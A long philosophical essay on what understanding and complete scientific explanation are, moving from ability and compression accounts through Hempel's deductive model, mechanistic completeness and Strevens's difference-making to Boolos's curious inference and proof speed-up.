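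Other philosophers, including Catherine Elgin, Henk de Regt and Daniel Wilkenfeld, start with what people who understand can do. A mechanic who understands engines, for example, can make sense of one she has never seen. Wilkenfeld (2013), in *Understanding as representation manipulability*, describes understanding as a capacity to manipulate a mental representation of the thing understood. Alison Hills calls the ability "cognitive control". In her example, someone accepts on another person's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but has only a dim sense of how that duty makes giving right. To understand, he must be able to use the connection, for instance to work out what it implies about donating to an opera house.

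The best argument for this view comes from how we judge each other. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, points out that we assess someone's understanding by whether she performs correctly, not by guessing at the representations in her head. If she performed incorrectly, we would call her mental model wrong. He accepts that a mental model may well cause the performance.

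The operator is an awkward case for the view that understanding is an ability, because she can predict the lamp perfectly. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, discuss a similar case with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of measurements and gets 83 percent of a test right. The other calculates ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time, and gets only 76 percent right because it ignores air resistance. Someone who holds the ability view can still favor the formula, because it gives an answer for times that are missing from the table. This reply does not work against the operator, because her book covers every setting.

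The ability view therefore has to count other abilities. Hills's list includes constructing, following and modifying explanations, and the operator can't construct one. Without that requirement, a bigger book would keep adding to her understanding. If the book also covered faults, so that each switch might work normally, be dead or always send current, it would need 60,466,176 lines. The operator could then answer many questions about what would happen if the box were damaged, but she would still have no idea why. The ability could be hers rather than the book's, since she might in principle learn the book by heart. She seems to fall short because she doesn't know the reasons, so perhaps understanding is simply knowing them.

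### Is understanding just knowledge?

Kareem Khalifa and Emily Sullivan think that understanding involves no special mental power. In *EMU Defended*, Khalifa argues that philosophers can express everything important about scientific understanding in terms of explanations and how we come to know them. Sullivan argues that ordinary knowledge already requires abilities. For example, a driver knows that a traffic light is red only if she would have got the color right had it been green. Khalifa likewise calls the abilities involved in understanding "especially unspecial", because scientists use them whenever they test one explanation against another.

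On this account, the operator knows 1,024 facts about what the lamp does, but no explanation of any of them. The bigger book would only give her more facts. This assumes that a list of outcomes isn't itself an explanation, and whether that is true depends on one's theory of explanation.

Pritchard's example of the tides is the obvious objection, since the learner seems to know an explanation without understanding much. A defender can answer that she knows only one thin explanation, whereas an oceanographer knows many and how they connect. That seems right, and it makes the dispute with Hills seem smaller, because anyone who knew all those explanations well would also have most of the abilities Hills describes. Palmira (2019), in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, goes further and argues that knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. He is arguing against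 Paulina Sliwa, who holds that a person understands why something is so if and only if she has enough knowledge of why it is so. Sliwa can reply that the learner doesn't know enough. It is harder for her to explain cases, mostly involving luck, in which someone seems to understand without knowing at all.

### Foresight and compression

De Regt argues that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. One sign of this is that they can foresee the theory's typical consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can see that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will move faster and hit the walls harder and more often. Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* (2019) supports this idea with another example. If a scientist's computer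 freezes mid-calculation, we don't usually conclude that she has stopped understanding the phenomenon.

The operator is the opposite of this scientist, because she has every exact answer but no foresight. Anyone who knows about the relay can see that raising another switch will never turn the lamp off. The operator would have to compare 5,120 pairs of lines in her book to establish this, and she would still have no theory that implied it.

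An intelligible theory can be false, however. Eighteenth-century chemists could predict a good deal with the theory that burning things give off phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist. De Regt and Victor Gijsbers accept that these chemists understood combustion, while others, including Khalifa, are more cautious about whether understanding can be based on a false theory. A theory may also be intelligible to one group of scientists and not to another. This is less of a problem, and explainability depends on the audience in the same way.

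Wilkenfeld proposed in 2019 that understanding is a kind of compression. In a given context, one person understands a thing better than another person does to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. He measures size using minimum description length, a concept from statistics that adds the length of a general hypothesis to the length of the data when described using that hypothesis. For example, a long sequence of alternating zeros and ones takes up a lot of space if written out, but "alternate, starting with 0" is enough to recreate it.

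Wilkenfeld's best example is a fellow student who prepared for a logic exam by memorizing an entire proof that a certain system of rules was sound. If he had forgotten even one trivial step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers much less of the proof, perhaps only the rules and the general strategy, and rebuilds the rest. The operator resembles the student because she stores every answer separately and can't generate any of them from anything simpler, so on this account she understands almost nothing. Swapping the book for a computer wouldn't help, since Wilkenfeld attributes little understanding to someone who only knows which button starts the program.

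One objection to Wilkenfeld's account is that some compression has nothing to do with understanding. For example, a computer could shorten the text of a proof by exploiting repeated symbols. Wilkenfeld replies that people can hardly ever use that sort of compression, and that his account is about people. This reply doesn't cover a second operator who has noticed that the lamp lights whenever at least six switches are up. She has compressed 1,024 lines into one short sentence that anyone can use, but she still can't say why it takes six switches and not five, or what a different relay would do.

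Wilkenfeld could answer that when people want causal information, her sentence doesn't generate any. That is correct, but it means compression alone isn't enough, and what she compresses has to include the dependence relations. *Compressing Graphs* (2023) combines the two ideas by modeling what a person understands as a network that can be compressed. Compression then explains how a person can hold something as complicated as an engine in mind.

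### The feeling of understanding

People often judge their own understanding by a feeling that something makes sense. Hempel was reluctant to connect explanation with understanding partly because he associated understanding with this feeling, which a bad explanation can produce. De Regt replied that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Conspiracy theorists can have it about plots that never existed, and a mechanic may diagnose and explain a fault correctly without feeling anything, or while doubting that she is right. Ylikoski thinks the feeling is still useful as a signal to stop looking for more information, but the signal is fallible.

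In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published a set of experiments on how fallible people's sense of their own understanding is. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the basic design. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of these, then answered a question that required an understanding of the mechanism, and finally read an expert's explanation. Ylikoski adds that they rated their initial understanding again after each of these stages.

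The ratings fell, and many participants were surprised by how little they knew. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Other researchers later used data from Rozenblit and Keil's second and third studies to calculate an effect size of 0.49, or a drop of about half a standard deviation. People overestimated their knowledge of facts, film plots and procedures much less, so general overconfidence doesn't account for the result.

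Keil suggests several causes of the illusion. When a device is in front of us, we can see how some of its parts connect, and we may mistake what we see for something we remember. We may also confuse knowing what a part is for with knowing how it works. We rarely have to explain things, so we get little practice at noticing when we can't, and it is seldom clear when an explanation is complete. Ordinary language may add to the confusion. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker. That person wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. Education doesn't reliably prevent the illusion. In one study, graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, though not everyday topics. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026)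 suggests that easy access to search engines and AI may strengthen the illusion, because people count what they can look up as something they know, as the operator with her book might.

Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one device also makes people less confident that they understand others. They asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one of them, and rate all six again. The ratings fell even for the devices that people had not explained. Second ratings tend to be lower anyway, so two further experiments included a comparison group who copied out a text instead of explaining anything. Trying to explain one thing still led people to report knowing less about others. The drop that Rozenblit and Keil measured is usually attributed to people discovering gaps in their knowledge of the device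 they explain, but some of it may have been a general loss of confidence. This strengthens the case against trusting the feeling of understanding, because trying to explain a zipper can change how well people think they understand can openers without changing what they know about them.

### Luck and testimony

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who reaches the truth by luck can gain understanding. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a history book about the Comanche that is full of false statements, and a reader whose dyslexia happens to turn them all into true ones. He thinks the reader could come to understand the subject, because understanding depends on how she fits the information together. Grimm, Pritchard and Khalifa, among others, find this implausible.

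Pritchard and Hills think understanding is compatible with a milder kind of luck. Suppose that many sources give plausible but false accounts of why a house burned down, and only one correctly attributes the fire to the wiring. On their view, someone who happens to consult that source can understand why the house burned down, but she doesn't know why, because she could easily have picked another. If they are right, understanding isn't a kind of knowledge, and Khalifa and Sliwa are wrong. But studies of how people judge such cases have given mixed support, so the cases are a weak basis for choosing between the accounts.

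A more practical question is whether people can pass on understanding by testimony. A traveler can pass on the knowledge that the next train leaves at 4:15 just by saying so, but a teacher who understands diabetes can't be sure of passing on her understanding in the same way. Hills thinks this is because understanding is an ability, and we can't usually give people abilities by telling them things. Grimm's counterexample is that when someone arrives late and says "traffic", the person waiting understands at once why they are late.

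Both are right about their own examples. The person waiting already knows how traffic delays people and needs only one more piece of information, while the student of diabetes has to build most of the structure herself. Similarly, telling the operator that the box contains a relay that needs six units of current might be enough if she were an electrician, but if she had never heard of a relay, she would just have one more fact to add to her book.

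### Four practical tests

We can only judge whether someone understands a system by what they can do. Ylikoski lists three ways to show understanding of a thing: controlling it, predicting it and explaining it. Another may be applying what one knows to a similar system, as a mechanic does with an unfamiliar engine.

Prediction is the easiest to test, and Ylikoski's rough measure is that understanding is better when the predictions are more precise and cover a wider range of circumstances. The cases must be new to the person, or the test only measures memory. This is why developers usually test a learned model on examples kept out of its training. The operator's book covers every setting, so no case is new to her and she predicts every one correctly. A person can also understand a system and predict it badly, since someone may know exactly why a tossed coin is unpredictable and still be wrong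 half the time.

A better test is to ask what would happen if part of the system were different. The change has to affect the mechanism, because the operator can look up the answer to any question about the switches. Suppose an engineer plans to fit a more sensitive relay that needs only five units of current. The lamp will then also light on the 252 settings with exactly five switches up. Anyone who knows how the box works can predict this, but the operator can't, and neither can her colleague who knows only the rule about six. A book that also covered different relays would let the operator answer this question, but the examiner could then ask about a weaker battery, and each new kind of change would multiply the number of lines in the book.

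Transferring knowledge to a similar system is a harder test. Given a similar box with twelve switches, the operator would need a new book with 4,096 lines. Someone who understood the first box would guess that the second also adds up currents, and would try a few settings to find out how many switches it takes. Failing this test is weaker evidence of a lack of understanding than failing to foresee a change, because two machines that look alike may work differently inside. The examiner has to know that they are similar in the relevant way.

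The operator most plainly fails the test of stating reasons. Ylikoski argues that science requires stating reasons because scientists have to make their knowledge explicit, whereas a person may control or predict something without being able to say how. Linda Zagzebski finds it implausible that anyone could understand a subject such as the American Civil War without being able to explain how its elements depend on one another. Grimm allows that understanding can be inarticulate, and a mechanic who can repair any engine but explains badly seems to be an example. Stating reasons without understanding them is more common, since students can memorize reasons as easily as facts. An examiner can catch them by asking why the lamp is dark when five switches are up, then repeating the question for the box with the new relay. A student who has only memorized the reason will answer both times that the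 relay needs six units, although with the new relay the lamp would be on.

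## What an explanation is, and when it is complete

An examiner who asks for reasons needs a way to distinguish them from other true statements about the system. On the dominant twentieth-century view, to explain a fact is to deduce it from laws of nature and the circumstances, and the reasons are the premises of that deduction.

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, open with the example of a thermometer dipped in hot water, whose mercury drops briefly before it rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. The explanation combines statements about the circumstances (a glass tube partly filled with mercury, hot water) with general laws (how glass and mercury expand, how slowly glass conducts heat). Together they entail that the mercury will drop and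 then rise.

Hempel and Oppenheim call the statement to be explained the explanandum and the statements that explain it the explanans. They set four conditions:

- The explanandum follows logically from the explanans.
- The explanans contains general laws, and the deduction fails without them.
- Experiment or observation could, at least in principle, test the explanans.
- The explanans is true.

They considered weakening the last condition to require only that the evidence support the explanans well. But an explanation could then be correct for a century and stop being correct when new evidence arrived. They preferred to say that such an explanation had never been correct. By this standard, the phlogiston theory explained nothing, regardless of what the chemists who used it understood.

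The same pattern can be used to explain laws. Galileo's law of falling bodies, for instance, follows from Newton's laws together with the mass and radius of the earth. The pattern also makes explanation and prediction the same kind of argument. The argument about the mercury explains the drop if we already know it happened, and predicts it if we don't.

Not every true generalization is a law. Hempel's example was "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald", which might be true but would not explain why any member is bald. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, philosophers still have no generally accepted account of what separates laws from accidents like this one.

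### The flagpole and the hexed salt

Suppose a flagpole is 10 meters high and the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow's length is the pole's height divided by the tangent of the sun's angle. The tangent of 45 degrees is 1, so the shadow is 10 meters long. This derivation meets all four conditions, and it seems to explain the shadow's length.

We can also reverse the argument. The shadow is 10 meters long, the sun is at 45 degrees, and light travels in straight lines, so the pole is 10 meters high. The premises are still true and the deduction is still valid. This is a good way to measure a flagpole, but the shadow isn't the reason the pole is 10 meters high.

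The explanation in Henry Kyburg's example fails in another way. A witch hexes some table salt by touching it with her wand. All salt hexed this way dissolves in water, so when someone puts this salt in water, it dissolves. Again the premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the hex has nothing to do with why the salt dissolves. A defender who denies that "all hexed salt dissolves" is a law needs a principled reason, because the generalization has no exceptions and would hold for any salt the witch might hex tomorrow.

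Logic permits both of these arguments. Adding a true premise to a valid argument leaves it valid, and a premise and a conclusion can change places when the deduction works in both directions. Either change can ruin an explanation. The philosopher Wesley Salmon described the first problem when he said that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations".

Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions may also be too strict. Michael Scriven pointed out that "my knee hit the desk" explains why the inkwell tipped over, although it mentions no law. Hempel replied that the speaker means the knee caused the spill, and that "caused" tacitly asserts that there is a relevant law. Perhaps it does, but the speaker can explain the spill this way without being able to state the law.

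### Rival accounts of the flagpole

Salmon gave the obvious diagnosis that the pole causes the shadow, not the other way around. Hempel would have found this unhelpful, because he wanted to analyze causes in terms of laws and not take them for granted. The later accounts differ mostly on where the direction of explanation comes from.

Philip Kitcher tried to use unification to show why the length of a flagpole's shadow doesn't explain the flagpole's height. He thought that science explains by deriving as many facts as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible, where each pattern tightly restricts the arguments that fit it. We already have a pattern that derives the size of things, including flagpoles, mountains and stars, from how they came into being and what has happened to them since. Adding a second pattern that derives sizes from shadows would give us no new conclusions.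 Replacing the first pattern with it would lose conclusions, because many things cast no usable shadow. The derivation from the shadow therefore doesn't belong to the most unified set of arguments, so on this account it doesn't explain the height.

Eric Barnes found a case where Kitcher's account fails. Newton's laws let us derive the planets' future positions and velocities from their present ones, and also the present ones from the future ones. The two patterns of derivation are equally unified, yet we think that the present explains the future and not the reverse. Kitcher could have said that physics has no direction here, but he had claimed to recover our ordinary causal judgments from unification alone, and Barnes's example counts heavily against that claim.

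On James Woodward's account, as Craver summarizes it in *When mechanistic models explain*, explanations let us say how a system would behave under a range of interventions, and deeper explanations cover a wider range. An intervention changes one thing without changing anything that could affect the outcome by another route. Cutting two meters off the pole shortens the shadow to eight meters, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its tip doesn't change the pole. Similarly, the salt would still dissolve without the hex, but not without the water.

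The question about the more sensitive relay, which the operator of the box of switches couldn't answer, was a test of this kind. Woodward's account handles both counterexamples better than its rivals do. But an intervention is itself a cause, so the account will disappoint anyone who hoped, like Hempel, to define causation in non-causal terms.

Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver proposed in 2000 that explaining something often means describing a mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), they define a mechanism as things and their activities, organized so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to a final one. In the case of the flagpole, sunlight travels towards the ground, the pole blocks some of it, and a strip of ground stays dark. No such series of steps leads from the dark strip to the height of the pole,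 which was set in the workshop where the pole was made.

This tells us more than saying that the pole causes the shadow, but an account can list parts and steps and still choose the wrong ones. Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, imagines a nerve cell whose membrane vibrates slightly whenever chemicals called neurotransmitters reach it. The cell then releases neurotransmitters of its own, but the vibration plays no part in the release. A model that included the vibration as a step between the arrival and the release could still get every output right. To exclude that model, mechanists need a test for what counts as a cause, and several of them use Woodward's.

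Bas van Fraassen denied that the direction of explanation exists in the world. He held that an explanation answers a question of the form "Why this rather than that?", and that the context determines both the alternatives and what sort of answer is relevant. In his story, someone built a tower to a certain height so that it would cast a shadow of a certain length, and he suggests that in this context the shadow explains the height. Kitcher and Salmon replied that the builder's wish for the shadow, which came before the tower, explains the height. They also objected that van Fraassen puts no limits on what counts as relevant, so the positions of the stars could explain the time of someone's death. He can say that current science rules this out, but that is little help when scientists agree on the facts and disagree about what explains what.

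His point about alternatives still holds despite these objections. "Why is this conductor warped?" may mean "Why this one and not that one?" or "Why now, when it was straight before?", and the answers may have nothing in common. Even someone who believes causes are objective can accept this, because choosing which question to ask doesn't determine its answer.

All of these replies to the flagpole example are about things that happen. Nothing in mathematics causes anything, so whether a proof can explain a theorem needs a separate discussion.

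### Sketches and the ideal text

Hempel and Oppenheim knew that most everyday explanations fall short of their conditions. Someone might say that a car turned over because a tire blew out at high speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone. Hempel called an account like this an explanation sketch, because it indicates only vaguely which laws and conditions matter and leaves the details to further research.

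In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science*, Hempel regards "the butter melted because I put it in a hot pan" as harmlessly incomplete, since anyone can supply the rest. He contrasts it with a more seriously incomplete explanation, Freud's account of why he once wrote "Thursday, October 20th" under a date in September. Freud had few patients at the time, and one was due to arrive on October 20, so he took the slip to express a wish that the day had come. Even if we grant Freud a law that slips express wishes, it follows only that he would make some slip expressing this wish, not that he would make this particular one. Hempel calls the explanation partial, and reserves "deductively complete" for explanations that entail the explanandum exactly as stated.

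Completeness in this sense depends on how specific the explanandum is. Suppose someone heats a copper rod while stretching it, and it gets longer. Copper lengthens when heated and when stretched, so the lengthening can be deduced from either the heating or the stretching. Hempel considers either argument a complete explanation of the bare fact that the rod lengthened. Explaining why it lengthened by a particular amount would require both the heating and the stretching, along with a quantitative law for their joint effect.

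That seems too lenient. Someone who hears only about the heating has missed one of the two things that lengthened the rod. The argument about the hexed salt is also deductively complete. So an explanation can be complete in Hempel's sense and still leave out something relevant or include something irrelevant.

Peter Railton's *Probability, Explanation, and Information* (1981) describes an "ideal explanatory text" that would contain every cause leading up to an event, every link between those causes, the mechanisms at every level of detail, and derivations of all the laws involved. If time has no beginning, or is infinitely divisible, the text is infinitely long. Nobody will ever write one, and Railton doesn't want anyone to. Actual explanations give information about the text, and the more they give, the better they are. "The Geiger counter is clicking because there is uranium in that rock"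 describes one central feature of the text, which would also cover radioactive decay and the workings of the counter. David Lewis's *Causal Explanation* similarly argues that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history.

One odd consequence of Railton's account is that "the ideal text is more than a hundred words long" counts as an explanation of almost anything. Railton accepts this but puts such remarks at the bottom of the scale. He thinks scientists aim to be able to produce any part of the ideal text on request. This resembles the view that understanding is an ability, but Railton assigns the ability to a whole community, so a chemist can leave explaining the origin of her chemicals to a cosmologist.

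Even the ideal text doesn't answer every question. A uranium-238 nucleus has a probability of 1 − e^(−λt) of decaying within a time t, where λ is a constant that physicists can derive from quantum theory. Over one year the probability is about one in 6.5 billion. If a nucleus decays in that year, the text contains a derivation of the probability and a statement that the decay happened. It doesn't explain why this nucleus decayed and its neighbor didn't. On the usual interpretation of quantum theory that question has no answer, so nothing is missing from the text. A complete explanation, unlike a complete theory, can therefore leave a question open, provided that the question has no answer.

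### Why the car stalled

Suppose a driver sets out with four liters of gasoline in a car that uses eight liters per hundred kilometers. After fifty kilometers, the engine stops. Why did it stop?

The driver says that the car stopped because the tank was empty. A mechanic says that the fuel pump drew in air, so the pressure in the fuel line fell and the injectors sprayed no fuel into the cylinders. Without burning fuel, there was no hot gas to push the pistons, and friction and the work of compressing air stopped the engine. A physicist with impossible powers of measurement gives the position and velocity of every molecule in and around the car during its last second of running, and the laws that govern them.

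All three accounts are true, and each is more detailed than the one before, but which is most complete depends on the question. If the driver wants to know why the car stalled today and not yesterday, the answer is the empty tank, because the injectors worked the same way on both days. If she wants to know why an engine stops without fuel instead of continuing to spin, "the tank was empty" doesn't answer her question, and she needs the mechanic's account. If she asks why the car stalled after fifty kilometers and not sixty, she needs to know about the four liters and the rate of consumption. The physicist's account is the most detailed, but it leaves out both of these facts because it starts one second before the stall.

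In 2020, Carl Craver and David Kaplan used contrasts like these to define what they call Salmon-completeness, after Wesley Salmon. As quoted in Kohar's talk *mechanistic explanatory texts*, the complete mechanism for P versus P′ consists of "all and only the factors constitutively relevant to P versus P′", where P is what happened and P′ is the alternative. A factor is constitutively relevant if it is part of how the system works, rather than part of its history, and contributes to the difference between P and P′. Craver usually tests this by changing the factor to see if the system's behavior changes, and changing the system's behavior to see if the factor changes. For example, blocking an injector changes how the engine runs, and making the engine run faster changes what the injector does. The car radio fails this test because blocking it does nothing to the engine.

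For an engine that stops rather than continuing to spin, the list includes the dry injectors, the missing combustion, the friction and the compression. It excludes the radio, the color of the pump and the exact number of air molecules in the cylinders. The word "all" makes an account that omits the friction incomplete, and the word "only" rules out adding a witch. Earlier events, such as the driver's decision not to stop for gasoline, belong to a separate explanation of how the car came to be in this state, which can itself be complete or incomplete.

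### Is more detail always better?

Craver and Kaplan were answering an objection from Robert Batterman and Collin Rice, and from Arnon Levy and William Bechtel, who had taken mechanists to believe that every added detail about a mechanism improves the explanation. If mechanists do believe this, their account doesn't fit science, because scientists leave out most of what they know about a system and often seem to explain it better as a result.

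The critics had some grounds for this reading. Craver had placed models on a scale that runs from the "mechanism sketch", which has gaps or vague words such as "process" and "encode" where the workings should be, to the ideally complete description, which he compared to Railton's text. He put Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 model near the sketch end. Its equations reproduce the electrical signal in the giant nerve fiber of the squid, but Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that they had not explained the signal. Craver agrees, because they didn't know what in the membrane produced it. Levy objects that a model can be sketchy on purpose. He thinks that Hodgkin and Huxley's model explains by leaving structural detail aside, and that mechanists call it a sketch only because they have no category for such models.

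Mechanists reply that they want more detail only where it is relevant. Craver had already written that ideally complete descriptions would be "utterly unilluminating to human beings", so this reply does not abandon an earlier position. Miłkowski (2016), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, likewise argues that computer models of the brain should include only causally relevant detail.

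That answers the crude version of the objection, but Levy's version is harder to answer because he thinks that leaving things out can itself help to explain, while Craver mostly treats it as a convenience. Contrasts may help here too. A molecular detail that differs from species to species can't explain why nerve fibers of many species all produce a signal of the same shape, so a complete account of that should omit it. The same detail is essential to explaining how the squid's membrane lets the current through, and the equations alone are only a sketch of that explanation.

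*Compare and Contrast* (Kohár and Krickel, 2020) identifies three problems with the definition. The first is the Odd Ontology problem. An engine has a mechanism for running, but it is odd to say that it has one for running-rather-than-stalling. The second is the Multiplication of Mechanisms problem. One event belongs to countless contrasts, and if each has its own mechanism, a single engine contains countless mechanisms. The third is the Ontic Completeness problem. The definition applies "complete" to the mechanism, although only an account of a mechanism can leave something out. All three seem solvable if the contrast is part of the question someone asks and completeness is a property of the answer, since the engine is then the same whichever contrast the question uses.

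Kohár and Krickel take two further challenges more seriously and offer answers to both. The first is that mechanists developed their tests of relevance for plain phenomena and have to show how the tests work for contrasts. The second is what Kohár and Krickel call the vertical version of the objection. An injector is relevant to the stall, its coil and spring are relevant to whether it opens, and these consist of atoms. If relevance passes down from whole to part, the complete account still has to include the physics of those atoms. A contrast excludes some of this detail, because the engine would have stalled whatever the exact positions of the atoms, but it doesn't exclude all of it, because the spring has to be elastic and its atoms explain why it is.

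Franklin-Hall doubts that mechanists can say where an explanation should stop. She describes a model that divides a nerve cell into four large chunks, each of which changes the state of the next until the last one releases neurotransmitters. Every statement in it is true and every link is causal, but no biologist would accept it as an explanation. Another of her models describes the cell atom by atom. Mechanists say a model should use the right parts at the right level, but she argues that they haven't yet said what makes the parts or the level right. Her criticism also applies to Craver and Kaplan's definition, since a list of all and only the relevant factors can still describe those factors in useless terms. Anyone who wants to measure the completeness of an account of a neural network, whose parts don't come with labels, faces the same problem.

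Even when researchers agree on the parts, it is hard to know whether any are missing. In *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, Baetu (2015) suggests using simulations to check. Researchers put the known parts and their measured properties into a mathematical model and test whether these are enough to produce the phenomenon. If a simulated engine keeps running with an empty tank, the explanation is missing something. A successful simulation is weaker evidence that the explanation is complete, because two omissions can cancel each other out.

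### Removing what makes no difference

Michael Strevens has a procedure for finding the right amount of detail in an explanation. He starts with a true, detailed causal account that entails the event. The deduction has to follow the actual causal process, which rules out explaining a flagpole's height by the length of its shadow. He then removes or weakens each statement in turn, as long as what remains still entails the event. The statements left at the end describe what made a difference.

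The procedure first drops the radio's molecules from the physicist's account of the car, because the account still implies that the engine stops. It can also replace the exact state of the air in the cylinders with a rough range of temperatures and pressures, and the contents of the injectors with "no gasoline". After enough of these steps, the account reads much like the mechanic's, with its laws spelled out and much of it stated more generally. In the salt example, the procedure immediately removes the hex but keeps the water.

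The procedure needs a limit on how far it can weaken a statement. "Either no gasoline reached the cylinders or the crankshaft snapped" is weaker than "no gasoline reached the cylinders", but with suitable laws it still entails that the engine stopped. If the procedure always chose the weaker statement, it would end with a list of everything that can stop an engine. Strevens therefore requires that the conditions left in the account all produce the event by the same kind of causal process. This is reasonable, but someone has to judge which processes are of the same kind, and that is close to the judgment about parts and levels that Franklin-Hall found missing.

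Bradley (2020), in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, argues that omitting information never improves an explanation. He divides an explanation into a base, which states what was the case, and a link, which is an "if" statement connecting the base to the event. Suppose a conductor is annoyed because Bob coughed during the concert, and would have been annoyed by anyone's cough. The link should not mention Bob, because "If someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed" covers more cases than "If Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed" and so gives more information. The base should still name him, because "Bob coughed" gives more information than "someone coughed". The apparent benefit of leaving out details therefore comes from having a more informative link.

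Bradley is right about links, and this explains why general accounts are often better. "If no gasoline reaches the cylinders, the engine stops" is more useful to a driver than the same statement restricted to red cars. His view of bases is harder to accept. He says that relevance plays no role in his account, and "someone hexed the salt and put it in water" gives more information than "someone put the salt in water", so the hex should improve the explanation, other things being equal. Bradley could answer that the hex does no harm, because the link mentions only the water and so shows that the hex had no effect. But he claims that added information always makes an explanation better, and learning about the hex tells a person more about the salt without helping them understand why it dissolved.

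Strevens's procedure therefore comes closer to what a complete explanation should contain, but it doesn't guarantee a short one. An explanation of why White can force mate in the 549-move chess ending must cover every defense Black might try. Removing whatever makes no difference would cut a great deal from the tablebase, but what remained might still be far too long for any player to follow.

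## Proofs that settle a question without explaining it

In 1987 the logician George Boolos published an inference that is a far more extreme case than the 549-move chess win. A reader can quickly see that the inference is valid, but nobody could ever write out its derivation in first-order logic.

### Boolos's curious inference

Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, gives Boolos's five premises, which hold for all n and x:

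1. f(n, 1) = s1
2. f(1, sx) = ssf(1, x)
3. f(sn, sx) = f(n, f(sn, x))
4. D(1)
5. If D(x), then D(sx)

The conclusion is D(f(ssss1, ssss1)).

The symbol s can be read as "the number after", so that ssss1 is five, and D as any property of numbers. By premises 4 and 5, 1 has the property, and whenever a number has it, so does the next. The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has it. This seems obvious, because f(5, 5) is a whole number, and counting up from 1 eventually reaches it.

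The trouble is that f(5, 5) is so large. Premises 1 to 3 make f(1, x) equal to 2x, f(2, x) equal to 2^x, and f(3, x) equal to a tower of x twos, so f(3, 4) = 2^(2^(2^2)) = 65,536. They also give f(4, 2) = 4. Therefore f(4, 3) = f(3, 4) = 65,536, and f(4, 4) = f(3, 65,536), a tower of 65,536 twos. (Ketland prints 64,536 for 65,536, which must be a slip.) f(5, 5) is far larger than f(4, 4). Even a tower of five twos has 19,729 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

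First-order logic is complete, so a derivation must exist. The obvious one starts with D(1), uses premise 5 to get D(s1), uses it again to get D(ss1), and continues up to D(f(5, 5)). There may be shorter derivations, but Boolos estimated that any derivation in a standard first-order system has at least f(4, 4) symbols.

In second-order logic, where "every" can also range over sets of objects, a proof fits on about a page. Call a number reachable if it belongs to every set that contains 1 and that, whenever it contains a number, also contains the next one. The proof runs as follows:

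- If x is reachable, so is f(1, x). This is true when x is 1, because f(1, 1) = s1, and raising x by one adds only two to the value.
- Suppose that for some n, f(n, x) is reachable whenever x is. Then the same goes for sn. It is true when x is 1, because f(sn, 1) = s1. And if f(sn, x) is reachable, then so is f(n, f(sn, x)), which is f(sn, sx) by premise 3.
- It follows that f(n, x) is reachable for all reachable n and x, so f(5, 5) is reachable. By premises 4 and 5, the numbers with property D form a set that contains 1 and always contains the next number. So f(5, 5) belongs to it.

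Ketland (2022), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, divided the proof into fourteen lemmas, each of which the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL verified quickly.

Boolos concluded that no standard first-order system is a satisfactory idealization of how people recognize that one statement follows from others. That seems right, since readers don't search through f(4, 4) symbols to see that the conclusion follows. Besides certifying the conclusion, the short proof shows that f, however fast it grows, always yields numbers that one can count to.

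### Pigeonholes and speed-up

Unlike the long derivation, the short proof assumes that sets exist, in particular a set of all the reachable numbers. Ketland uses this against nominalists, who deny that numbers and sets exist. They presumably accept that Boolos's inference is valid, but the only reason for accepting it that anyone could write down refers to things they don't believe in.

In Ketland's own example, there are 100 people in a room and 99 houses in a street, and each person lives in exactly one of the houses. So at least two of them share a house. The non-mathematicians he asked found inferences like this obvious, and a mathematician can prove this one in a few lines by comparing the two numbers. But in first-order logic without numbers, even the premises are long. "There are at least three people" becomes "there are x, y and z, all different, and each is a person". Written this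 way, "there are at least 100 people" needs a separate clause for each of 4,950 pairs, stating that its two members are different.

Ketland's educated guess is that the shortest derivation without numbers or sets would probably have more than 100 million symbols. His theorem-proving program took 21 minutes on a version of size seven, which suggests that the difficulty grows fast. But the logician Samuel Buss proved in 1987 that the length of such proofs grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, roughly the twentieth. For 100 people that allows some 10^40 symbols, so the limit is too high to narrow down the true length much.

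Kurt Gödel had announced a general result of this kind in 1936. First-order arithmetic is about numbers, second-order arithmetic adds sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds sets of those sets, and so on. Gödel claimed that, for any computable function g, however fast it grows, infinitely many statements provable in arithmetic of one order have much shorter proofs one order up. If the shortest proof of such a statement in the higher order has l steps, the shortest proof in the lower order has more than g(l). Gödel published no proof. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first one publicly known.

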